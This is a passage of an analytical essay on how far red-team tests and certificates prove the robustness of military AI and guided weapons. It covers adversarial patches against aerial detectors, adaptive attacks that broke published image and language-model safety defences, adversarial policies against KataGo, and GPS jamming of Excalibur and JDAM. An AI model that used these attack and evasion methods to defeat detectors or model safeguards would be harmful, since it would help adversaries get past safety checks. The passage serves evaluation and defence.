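A hundred times as many copies, all classified as a tank, would raise the radius only to 1.86. Increasing $\sigma$ raises the radius faster, but heavy noise hides the details that distinguish one class from another. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet reflect this trade-off. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

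| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 1.0 | 37 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2.0 | 19 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 3.0 | 12 per cent | 44 per cent |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel, or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. A cardboard box that covers a tenth of a 224-by-224 picture and changes the pixel values there by half their range makes a change with a length of about 61, or 20 times the largest radius in the table. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of the method to regions of other shapes and a line of work with negative results for the method.

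A certificate also offers no protection against decoys, because it guarantees only that small changes to the picture won't change the classifier's answer. If the classifier mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, the system may well issue a valid certificate for "tank". The accuracy figures in the table are averages over ordinary test pictures, so they apply only if the test set represents the scene in front of the camera before any small change.

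Formal verification seeks the same kind of guarantee by analysing the network's calculations instead of sampling its answers. Exact methods determine whether any change to a picture within a set limit alters the network's answer. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked by 2019 on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and even those networks needed special training that made them less capable. Conservative methods are faster. Some calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value an altered picture could produce. If the final ranges allow only one answer, the method certifies the picture. Otherwise it gives no certificate, even though the picture may be safe.

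One small network on RobustBench, published in 2020, classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but its worst-case reliability on the test set is known to within half a percentage point. Verification proved that it classifies at least 32.24 per cent of the test pictures correctly under any change within the limit, and under AutoAttack it still classified 32.64 per cent correctly. For the top entry, the attack result of 73.71 per cent is an upper limit, and the ranking lists no proven lower limit.

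### Printed patches on aircraft and cars

An enemy can lay something on a target before a drone photographs it, but can rarely edit the picture inside the drone's computer. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach in software for aircraft seen from above. The researchers, mostly from the Dutch research institute TNO with some from the Dutch defence ministry, attacked YOLOv2, a neural network that marks objects in a picture and gives each a confidence score. They pasted a coloured patch onto the aircraft in 2,200 pictures and used the gradient to adjust it until the detector's confidence fell. They turned and scaled the patch at random so that one pattern would work on many aircraft. The process took about 30 hours on a single graphics card.

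They then tested the patches on 850 other pictures. As a control, they also pasted on random-noise patches of the same size to measure the effect of just covering part of the aircraft. The scores are average precision, which combines missed aircraft and false alarms across all thresholds. Patch widths are relative to a rectangle drawn around the aircraft.

| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
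|---|---|---|
| One fifth as wide and high, on the aircraft | 52.3 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| One tenth as wide and high, on the aircraft | 94.0 per cent | 37.8 per cent |
| One fifth as wide and high, beside the aircraft | 99.0 per cent | 83.3 per cent |

The unaltered pictures score 100 per cent by definition, because Adhikari and colleagues treated the detector's own results on them as correct. The smaller patch covers just 1 per cent of the rectangle, and nearly all of its effect comes from the pattern. The larger patch cut the score almost in half even when it contained only random noise. This fits Moore's remark that tyres on an aircraft's wings trouble computer-vision models, although tyres do not look like random noise and YOLOv2 is an old detector.

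Adhikari and colleagues did not print a patch, but they expected a printed one to work about as well, based on experiments with people holding or wearing printed patterns. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report both digital and printed results for cars. They attacked YOLOv3, a later version of the same detector, after training it further on overhead pictures of cars. One patch was a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof, and the other was a set of three long strips laid on the ground around the car. They tested the printed patches on three cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park, with 7,351 frames in all.

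In software, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 per cent on average, against 73 per cent for the roof sheet. When printed, the strips cut it by only 57 per cent in one set of footage and 25 per cent in another. The printed roof sheet worked much better over the side street, where it cut confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, but in the car park its effect ranged from 25 to 79 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips need precise placement relative to the car, while the sheet moves with it. The table of printed results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may be older than the rest of the work.

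A cut in confidence hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's reporting threshold. If the detector normally scores a car at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.4, a cut of 66 per cent hides it and a cut of 25 per cent does not. The printed tests compared the sheet with a bare roof, not with a sheet of random colours. In software, a random sheet on the roof cut average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and the computed pattern cut it to 6 per cent. Some of the printed sheet's effect may therefore have come from covering the roof.

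Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patch does not make it stronger, and may weaken it. Their confidence measure mostly supports this, but by average precision, the patches computed with simulated weather were slightly stronger in every comparison. A buyer reading such a study should check which measure matches the decision that the weapon or its operator makes.

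All these patches were designed for cameras that work in visible light. A thermal camera registers heat and a radar registers reflected radio waves, so a colour pattern on paper would do little against either. An attacker would need a pattern made from materials that change the target's temperature or radar echo, and results for printed paper give little indication of how well that would work.

### How much access the attacker needs

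Sceptics object that laboratory attackers get access that no enemy would have. Woo and Lee assume an attacker who knows the detector's design and all its parameters, and they describe their result as an upper bound on the detector's vulnerability. Adhikari and colleagues also had access to the detector, and they concede that an army hiding its aircraft would not know in advance which detector the other side uses. The CIFAR-10 attacks assume still more access, since the attacker changes individual pixel values after the camera has taken the picture, and someone with that much control over a weapon's computer could replace the whole picture.

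An attacker may not need the target network's parameters, because he can compute the change to an image on his own network and then use it against the target. Mądry and colleagues measured how well this works with separately trained networks of the same design. Each entry is the target's accuracy after a seven-step attack.

| Network used to compute the attack | Standard target | Hardened target |
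|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2 per cent | 87.3 per cent |
| Separate standard network | 0.0 per cent | 86.0 per cent |
| Separate hardened network | 79.7 per cent | 64.2 per cent |
| The target itself | 4.1 per cent | 50.0 per cent |

Secrecy protects a hardened network much better than a standard one. The attacker did not need access to the standard network. Attacks computed on his own copy worked slightly better than the seven-step attack computed on the target, so the latter was not the strongest attack available. Even a copy with a smaller design brought the target's accuracy down to 10.9 per cent. Access made a large difference against the hardened network. Attacks computed on an ordinary copy were nearly useless, and even those computed on a hardened copy did less damage than those computed on the target itself.

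These copies were unusually good, though, because the attacker had the same training pictures and method. Mądry and colleagues say that such closely matched networks are probably the worst case for the defender. An army might make a reasonably close copy if the enemy's detector began as a public model trained on public pictures, as Woo and Lee's did. It would have much more trouble copying one trained on secret imagery from an unfamiliar sensor. Adhikari and colleagues cite some evidence that patches can work across detector designs. Other researchers found that patterns computed to hide people from YOLO also fooled a differently built detector.

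The sceptics have a stronger argument when they ask why an enemy would bother to compute an attack. The Marines beat their detector with a box and a fir tree, without computing anything. This makes the threat worse for a buyer, because an attacker with little access to the system can use simple methods that fall outside any test limited to changes of 8 brightness steps. A network could keep 73.71 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and still miss a man under a box. Laboratory figures for small changes are the most exact measurements of worst-case reliability that exist, but they cover only some of the ways an enemy could get past a squad's detector. Finding out what an enemy with realistic access can do to a fielded system requires attacking it in the field, which is the purpose of DARPA's SABER programme.

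## Defences that passed their first attack and failed the next

A red team plays the enemy and searches for ways to make a system fail. If it finds one, the buyer knows the system has a weakness, but if it finds none, the buyer can't tell from the test report whether the system has no weakness within the limits of the test or has one that the team missed. Research on image classifiers has a long record of failed attacks to learn from, because designers publish their defences together with their own unsuccessful attempts to beat them, and other researchers then try again.

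### Old attacks on new defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed that these defences worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the network. Athalye and colleagues stayed within the limits each designer had set and defeated six defences completely and one partly. The table gives some of the results, which are comparable only within a row because the defences used different image datasets and limits.

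| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros | 50 per cent | 0 per cent |
| The same coding with adversarial training | 80 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Altering or rebuilding the picture before classifying it | over 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8 per cent | 0 per cent |
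| Replacing the picture with a more typical one close to it | 46 per cent | 9 per cent |

The designers had mostly tested their defences with attacks that follow the gradient, and the defences had spoiled the gradient without removing the failures. The brightness coding, for example, turns a brightness of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 into six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves that row unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower the brightness. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but replaced the coding's steps with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to find the failures.

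Randomly resizing the input image defeated earlier attacks because a change computed for one size often fails at another. The defence's designers had tested an attack on a few fixed resizing patterns at once, but dismissed an attack on every possible pattern as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging the gradient over many random resizings.

These are adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence they must beat. The designers' own results sometimes contained signs that an adaptive attack was needed. Attacks computed on a different network cut the accuracy of the hardened brightness coding to 67 per cent, while the direct attack on the defended network left it at 80. An attacker with more access should never do worse, so the direct attack was probably faulty. Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs. Other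 researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject this inference in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the signs do not cover every case.

Two of the nine defences performed as well as their designers had claimed. One was the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, whose model still classified 47 per cent of the pictures correctly. The other was a related method, for which its designers had claimed much less.

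### Thirteen more defences

Designers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They got round all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from the 57 per cent its designers had reported to less than 5 per cent. A detector for tampered pictures had caught 71.4 per cent of them in its designers' test but caught none in the re-test, so it was more likely to flag an ordinary picture than a tampered one.

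The tools were not new. Tramèr and colleagues blame the way designers used them, for example by taking an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence and running it unchanged on the new one. In other cases the designers simply stopped too early. One defence combined several networks that training had pushed to disagree in their errors, and its designers reported 48.4 per cent accuracy after an attack of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack a little at a time:

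| Change to the attack, added to the previous ones | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26 per cent |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20 per cent |
| 250 steps | 10 per cent |
| Three tries at each picture | 7 per cent |
| A different kind of attack on the pictures that remained | 5 per cent |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0 per cent |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps did not lower accuracy below 10 per cent, but repeating it and adding a second method reduced accuracy to zero. A tester who saw only the plateau might reasonably have concluded that 10 per cent was the network's true worst-case accuracy. When more effort with one method stops helping, other methods may still work.

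The two re-tests covered 22 defences in total, and their attacks beat 20 at least in part. Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences to illustrate different ideas, so this is not a failure rate for defences in general. But they did not choose them by result, and they report every defence they initially selected. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences meant to stop people from extracting harmful answers or planting hidden instructions. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate re-test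 in which attacks defeated all eight defences. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two adaptive attacks defeated fixed defences that had looked strong against known attacks. These success rates don't carry over to sensors, because an attacker can alter text in different ways from a camera image. But the designers made much the same mistake as in 2018, testing their defences with fixed lists of old attacks or with general methods that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

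### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The board game Go can be used to test whether a system that is very good at its task has few weaknesses left to find. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it faced an opponent trying to beat it in every training game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started it on early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see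 the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. By the zero-failure rule, that result shows a reliability of at least 99.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Both results are correct, but the 99.7 per cent figure applies only to the first attacker.

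The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much the program looks ahead. At that setting KataGo plays well above human strength. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to serve as a warning.

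Training this attacker took about 2,220 GPU-days, or roughly three weeks on 100 graphics processors (GPUs). That is 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, compared with 0.13 per cent for the first attacker.

The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, so a tester who chose opponents by general strength would never have picked it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the attacking program's game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Other players have since used the trick against several Go programs.

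This matters for an army that has no copy of its enemy's system. Without retraining, the attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against one other strong Go program and 3.5 per cent against another. The human expert adapted the idea better, and beat one of these programs even when that program searched far more deeply than it needs to beat people.

### Three repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about half as much computing as its original training had used, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

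In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this repair through later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In the first, an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The second used a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

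| Repair | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known trick positions, December 2023 network | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91 per cent |
| The same network | Ring trick | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| The same repair, May 2024 network | Ring trick | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Trained separately from the nine rounds | 512 | 81 per cent |
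| The same network | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4 per cent |
| The same network | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| Transformer network | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The nine-round network is the most useful case for a buyer. It lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. When it searched 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker stalled at a 4 per cent win rate, and another attempt from a different starting point also stalled. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have reported that the network was nearly safe as long as it searched deeply enough. But the last attacker in the series won 42 per cent of its games against the same network when the network searched sixteen times as much.

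Go should be a favourable case for the defender, as Tseng and colleagues point out, because the attacker can make only legal moves and human players easily learn to avoid the ring trick. No rulebook limits what an enemy can put in front of a weapon's sensor. But the attacker in Go played a huge number of training games against an exact copy of its target, which few armies could arrange. The results cover networks up to May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be stronger.

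### What a failed attack proves

Let $T$ be the set of attacks that a red team has tried, with leaving the input alone among them, and let $a(x)$ be the input that attack $a$ makes out of $x$. The test estimates

$$R_T = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in T} f\big(a(x)\big)\Big] \;\ge\; R_{\text{worst}}$$

The inequality holds because $T$ contains only some of the changes open to the enemy. Each attack the team adds can only lower $R_T$ or leave it unchanged. A buyer needs a lower limit on worst-case reliability, but an attack test gives only an upper limit. A robustness certificate gives a lower limit, but only for small changes to the input.

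The formula also shows why a team should score each input by the attack that works best on it, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If one attack defeats the classifier on 40 per cent of the pictures and another defeats it on a different 40 per cent, accuracy is 60 per cent under either attack alone, but only 20 per cent against an enemy who can choose the attack for each picture.

If a detector catches a red team in all of 299 attempts, the zero-failure rule gives 99 per cent reliability only for further attempts drawn at random from the same population. Future enemies are not a random draw from one team's ideas. The attempts are not independent either, since people on a team share habits and choose each new attempt based on the last. Repeating a fixed computer attack may add no evidence, because running the same calculation 299 times on the same picture gives the same answer each time.

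A failed attack is still evidence, and its weight depends on how good the team is at finding weaknesses. Let $p$ be the buyer's probability, before the test, that the system has a serious weakness, and $q$ the probability that the team would find it if it existed. After a failed attack, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If $p$ is 90 per cent, roughly the share of defences that fell in the two image re-tests, then a team that finds half of all such weaknesses lowers it only to 82 per cent when its search finds none. The figure falls to 47 per cent if the team finds nine in ten weaknesses, and to 8 per cent if it finds 99 in 100. Buyers rarely know $q$, the share their team finds. They could estimate it by giving the team systems with weaknesses that other people have already found, although the team may do worse against an unfamiliar type of weakness.

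The limits placed on the attacker matter as much as his skill. The adaptive attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* knows how the defence works but gets at most ten rounds of queries, so the test shows only whether a defence can survive ten rounds. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests a layered defence for programs that answer questions from stored documents, describes its own adaptive attacker as minimal and warns that a repaired detector might survive this attacker and fail against the next. Nasr and colleagues conclude that in a good test, the testers try as hard as possible to break a defence and then "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

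### Where the evidence has become stronger

Attack tests are still useful. Designers who publish their defences let strangers attack them, and a defence that survives several rounds of well-informed attack deserves more trust than one that only its makers have tested. Adversarial training earned its reputation this way, as almost a decade of attacks has not reduced its accuracy to zero. The best entry on RobustBench now scores far higher under attack than the network that Mądry and colleagues hardened in 2017, though a better attack could erase part of that gain. Large developers have also changed how they test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language model, describes trials in which the attacks are explicitly designed around the defences in place.

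Tseng and colleagues found that the Go repairs did raise the amount of computing needed for a successful attack. They also found that training against any one known attack takes much less computing than finding it. The search for attacks used 18 times as much as the training over their nine rounds. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if someone can find the attacks with less computing. Even the weak filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated stop some careless attackers, which may be all that a buyer needs against an enemy with little skill or time.

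Weapons get less outside testing because armies keep their software secret. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the code of all thirteen defences they examined, but no outside researcher can do that with a missile seeker, so the first well-informed outsider to attack it may be an enemy who has captured one. A buyer can partly compensate by hiring several red teams that do not share ideas, and by giving each full details of the defence, as Nasr and colleagues advise for human testers. If the supplier then repairs the system, the teams have to design new attacks for the repaired version, because replaying the old ones would repeat the test that the patched KataGo passed 1,000 times.

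## The Excalibur shell in test and under Russian jamming

The American Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates its crew programs before firing. It works out its position from GPS satellites and from an inertial unit, which tracks the shell's own motion. Armies seldom publish both a weapon's acceptance-test results and its results against an enemy who has learned to defeat it, but both are public for Excalibur, the second because of leaks. The figures show how fast a tested weapon can lose its value once an enemy responds to it, though they cannot show how a learned model fails, because Excalibur contains no machine learning.

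### What the Army accepted

The US Army tested the Excalibur 1b, the third version of the shell, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in January and February 2014. According to *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a summary by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), the shell was 97 per cent reliable against a requirement of 90 per cent. Its median miss was 2.0 metres, well within the 10 metres the Army had asked for. DOT&E also found that the shell met the accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming. The Army approved full-rate production that June.

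The 97 per cent is a point estimate, and the summary does not give the number of rounds behind it. Other tests of the 1b were small. Army Technology's *Excalibur round* reports about 30 rounds in a separate series at Yuma, and Microwave Journal reports 84 in the qualification flights. If the operational test had also used 30 rounds and one had failed, the estimate would be 97 per cent. But the Army could then have claimed, at 95 per cent confidence, only that reliability was at least 85 per cent. To claim at least 90 per cent with one failure, it would have needed 46 rounds.

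The summary does not describe the jammer, give the number of rounds fired under jamming or report their miss distance separately. DOT&E's *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, an early report on the programme, lists a looser requirement for the 1b under jamming, 20 metres instead of 10.

Earlier versions had done about as well in war as their tests suggested. The US Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2013) counts 653 rounds fired by American forces since 2007, with a field reliability above 86 per cent against a requirement of 85 per cent. The report also calls the shell "highly resistant" to GPS jamming, but the enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan were far less able to jam it than Russia is.

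### The record in Ukraine

Ukrainian military researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired from American howitzers between December 2022 and August 2023, around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut. Confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 per cent to 7 per cent in July and 6 per cent in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, which relays the New York Times's account of the confidential study. Kyiv Post dates the high to January. The researchers blamed Russian jamming. Ukraine stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped sending it.

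It would be wrong to say that Excalibur fell from 97 to 6 per cent, because the two figures measure different things. Reliability is the share of shells that work as designed. A confirmed hit requires several other things to go right as well:

$$P(\text{confirmed hit}) = P(\text{works}) \times P(\text{on the coordinates}) \times P(\text{target is there}) \times P(\text{someone sees it})$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles* reports "80 percent effects on target" for a little over 66 rounds fired in Iraq by July 2008, which is the nearest American figure to a hit rate. Ukraine's best month was well below that, perhaps because of jamming, the other probabilities in the product, or both. The press accounts do not identify the version of the shell that Ukraine fired, so it may not have been the one tested in 2014.

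The last term in the product certainly changed. The Washington Post, which obtained the Ukrainian assessments, reports that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that nobody saw where many of them landed. The study warned that this left the true success rate unclear. But the small number of shells cannot explain the fall by itself. If crews had fired only 50 shells in August and confirmed three hits, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 17 per cent, still far below 55 per cent. Poor observation could explain the whole fall only if the share of hits that observers confirmed had dropped to about a ninth of its earlier level.

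Kyiv Post reports that a drone crew may get a target's position or height wrong, and that gunners in a hurry may skip steps when programming the shell. DOT&E's early report had already warned that a direct hit needs a target location accurate to about 10 metres.

Jamming was probably the main cause of the ninefold fall, though we cannot tell from the study how much of the fall it explains. Artillery commanders also blamed jamming, and GPS-guided bombs lost accuracy in the same months. But guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not rely on GPS, and The Washington Post found no clear reason for their decline. If moving targets or worse observation during Ukraine's summer offensive hurt those shells, the same conditions probably hurt Excalibur too.

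### How a jammer defeats satellite guidance

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth, and their signals are extremely faint when they arrive. In RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington compares them with the output of the R-330Zh Zhitel, a Russian jammer. Engineers express signal power in dBm, a scale on which 0 is one thousandth of a watt and every 10 points multiply the power by ten. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −127 dBm. The Zhitel reportedly transmits 10 kilowatts, which is +70 dBm. (The article prints a minus sign, but its later figures require a plus.) Over 30 kilometres the jamming signal loses up to 126 decibels, so it arrives at

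$$70 - 126 = -56 \text{ dBm}$$

That is 71 decibels above the GPS signal, or about 13 million times as strong, provided that nothing stands in the way.

Receivers defend themselves by looking for a known code in the noise, and military ones accept only encrypted signals. Encryption makes it harder to pass off a false signal as real, but it does not stop a strong jammer from drowning out the true one. Withington also describes how an enemy might get round encryption by recording the real signal, altering it subtly and sending it out again at higher power. An antenna with several elements is a better defence against strong jamming, because it combines their signals to cancel whatever arrives from the jammer's direction. The more elements an antenna has, the more directions it can block. According to UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate*, an enemy needs to jam a 32-element receiver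 from at least 32 directions at once.

The result of a test against one jammer is therefore a poor guide to performance against stronger, closer or more numerous jammers. Received power is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so moving a jammer from 30 kilometres away to 3 makes its signal a hundred times as strong. By the rule for 32 elements, a four-element antenna could pass every trial against three jammers and lose the satellite signals when a fourth was switched on.

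The jammer's position matters too. According to DOT&E's early report, the Army expects the shell to finish its flight on the inertial unit if jammers are near the target. But if jamming keeps the shell from ever picking up GPS, it flies on like an ordinary shell and, as a safety measure, does not explode. Designers may have changed this behaviour before 2014, but if they did not, a test with jammers only around the target would have missed a serious weakness that an enemy could have exploited by jamming the earlier part of the flight.

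### A half-life for the hit rate

A simple model of the decline assumes that the hit rate loses the same proportion of its value each month. If $p_0$ is the rate at the start and $h$ is the half-life, the rate after $t$ months is

$$p(t) = p_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

Seven months separate January from August, so the two end points give

$$h = \frac{7\ln 2}{\ln(55/6)} \approx 2.2 \text{ months}$$

The model predicts 8 per cent for July, and the study recorded 7. This is a weak check, because July is so close to the end point that almost any smooth curve would pass near the recorded value. A sudden collapse in the spring would also fit the published figures.

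The study's cost figures suggest a slower decline in the hit rate. The cost per hit rose from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August, a factor of about 6.3, while the fall in the hit rate implies a factor of 9.2. If every shell cost the same, a hit rate of 6 per cent in August would imply about 38 per cent in January and a half-life of 2.6 months.

To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, a commander needs three shells at a hit rate of 55 per cent and 38 shells at 6 per cent. These figures assume that each shell hits or misses independently. Shells that fly past the same jammer may all miss together, so he may need more.

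Now suppose that a buyer accepts some weapon with a success rate of 97 per cent, needs at least 90, and sends it against an enemy who erodes that rate as fast as Excalibur's hit rate fell. It drops below the requirement after

$$2.2 \times \log_2\frac{97}{90} \approx 0.24 \text{ months}$$

or about a week. After a year the rate would be near 2 per cent, while a certificate with no expiry date would still read 97.

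A certificate should lapse when the enemy's equipment or behaviour changes, rather than on a fixed date. In January 2023, nine years after the Yuma test, the shell was still hitting more than half of its targets. Its hit rate began to decline because it was being used against an enemy with strong jammers and a reason to use them.

Repairs turn the curve into a sawtooth. If each repair restores the original 55 per cent and the decline then starts again at the same speed, the average depends on how often repairs arrive:

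| Time between repairs | Hit rate just before a repair | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 3 months | 21 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 6 months | 8 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 12 months | 1 per cent | 14 per cent |

Real repairs vary more. One may recover only part of the loss, and another may block a whole class of jammers and lengthen the half-life.

### Bombs that got repairs

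The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, went through this cycle in a few months. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and The Washington Post reports that success rates dropped within weeks. The manufacturer delivered a more resistant guidance system in May. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate was lowest in July. The rate was still above 60 per cent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bomb.

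A JDAM should land within about 5 metres of its target with GPS, and within 30 metres without it. According to the US Air Force, quoted in Kyiv Post, the second figure applies to flights of no more than 100 seconds, after the aircraft has given the bomb a good GPS position. Ukraine's winged version can glide about 70 kilometres, which takes nearly four minutes even at 300 metres per second, and Ukraine's Soviet-built jets may not give the bomb such a good position. These differences may explain why some jammed bombs missed by more than a kilometre.

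The GBU-39 is a smaller GPS-guided bomb. Nearly 90 per cent of those that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to the assessments, but the GLSDB, which launches the same bomb from the ground, proved ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that an unnamed weapon had failed for several reasons, including jamming, and experts took him to mean the GLSDB. A buyer could not have used the air-dropped bomb's success rate to predict the GLSDB's. The 90 per cent figure also covers six months at most, because Ukraine received its first GBU-39s in November 2023 and the assessments end in April 2024.

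LaPlante added that soldiers fighting for their lives will try a new weapon three times "and then they just throw it aside". A weapon that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so troops who did this would discard some useful weapons. They would also discard weapons before anyone had collected enough data to repair them.

Some repairs have taken years. The United States gave Ukraine more than 500 Puma reconnaissance drones in 2023, and jamming grounded them all. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine revives its grounded fleet of 500+ US-made Puma drones* reports that a Ukrainian company has fitted them with a radio that can switch away from jammed frequencies. *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the US Army requires Excalibur's would-be successor, its next long-range guided shell, to have a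 mode that works without GPS, and hopes to field the first ones by fiscal 2030. That would be about seven years after Excalibur's hit rate collapsed.

In May 2026 the State Department approved the sale of 1,532 more winged JDAM kits to Ukraine. Portal Obronny's *USA przekażą Ukrainie moduły JDAM-ER* notes that Russian jammers can still reduce their precision. Jammers are easy to find because they have to transmit, and Ukraine has also used drones to destroy known ones before it fires.

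### Russia's glide bombs

Ukrainian jamming also threw many of Russia's satellite-guided bombs off course in 2024, and Russia responded with antennas of four, then eight, twelve and sixteen elements. The developers of a Ukrainian jammer called Lima-Quant later claimed to have cut the bombs' effectiveness to zero, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina a dezvoltat un nou sistem de război electronic*, but they were describing their own product.

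Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes a more independent check, in which journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua counted bomb craters in satellite pictures of two stretches of the front. Bombs that miss tend to fall in open fields, while Ukrainian troops shelter in the belts of trees between the fields. In the 2025 picture of one stretch, 285 of 704 craters lay outside the fields. Random bombing would have put about 218 there, so the ratio of actual to expected craters was 1.3. On the other stretch, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 between May and July 2026. It fell slightly during those months, and the journalists think this may be because Ukrainian jammers were catching up.

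The ratios are not fully comparable, because they depend on the landscape. In the first picture, the ratio would have been only 3.2 even if all 704 bombs had landed outside the fields. The second stretch, with a ratio of 3.5, must therefore have had a smaller share of land outside the fields, which may explain some of the rise. The journalists also did not know where the Russians were aiming. *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* (Aris, 2026) argues that Russia makes up for poor aim with numbers, having launched 8,385 of the bombs in July alone. Both accounts can be true, because the bombs can become much more accurate and still miss most of the time.

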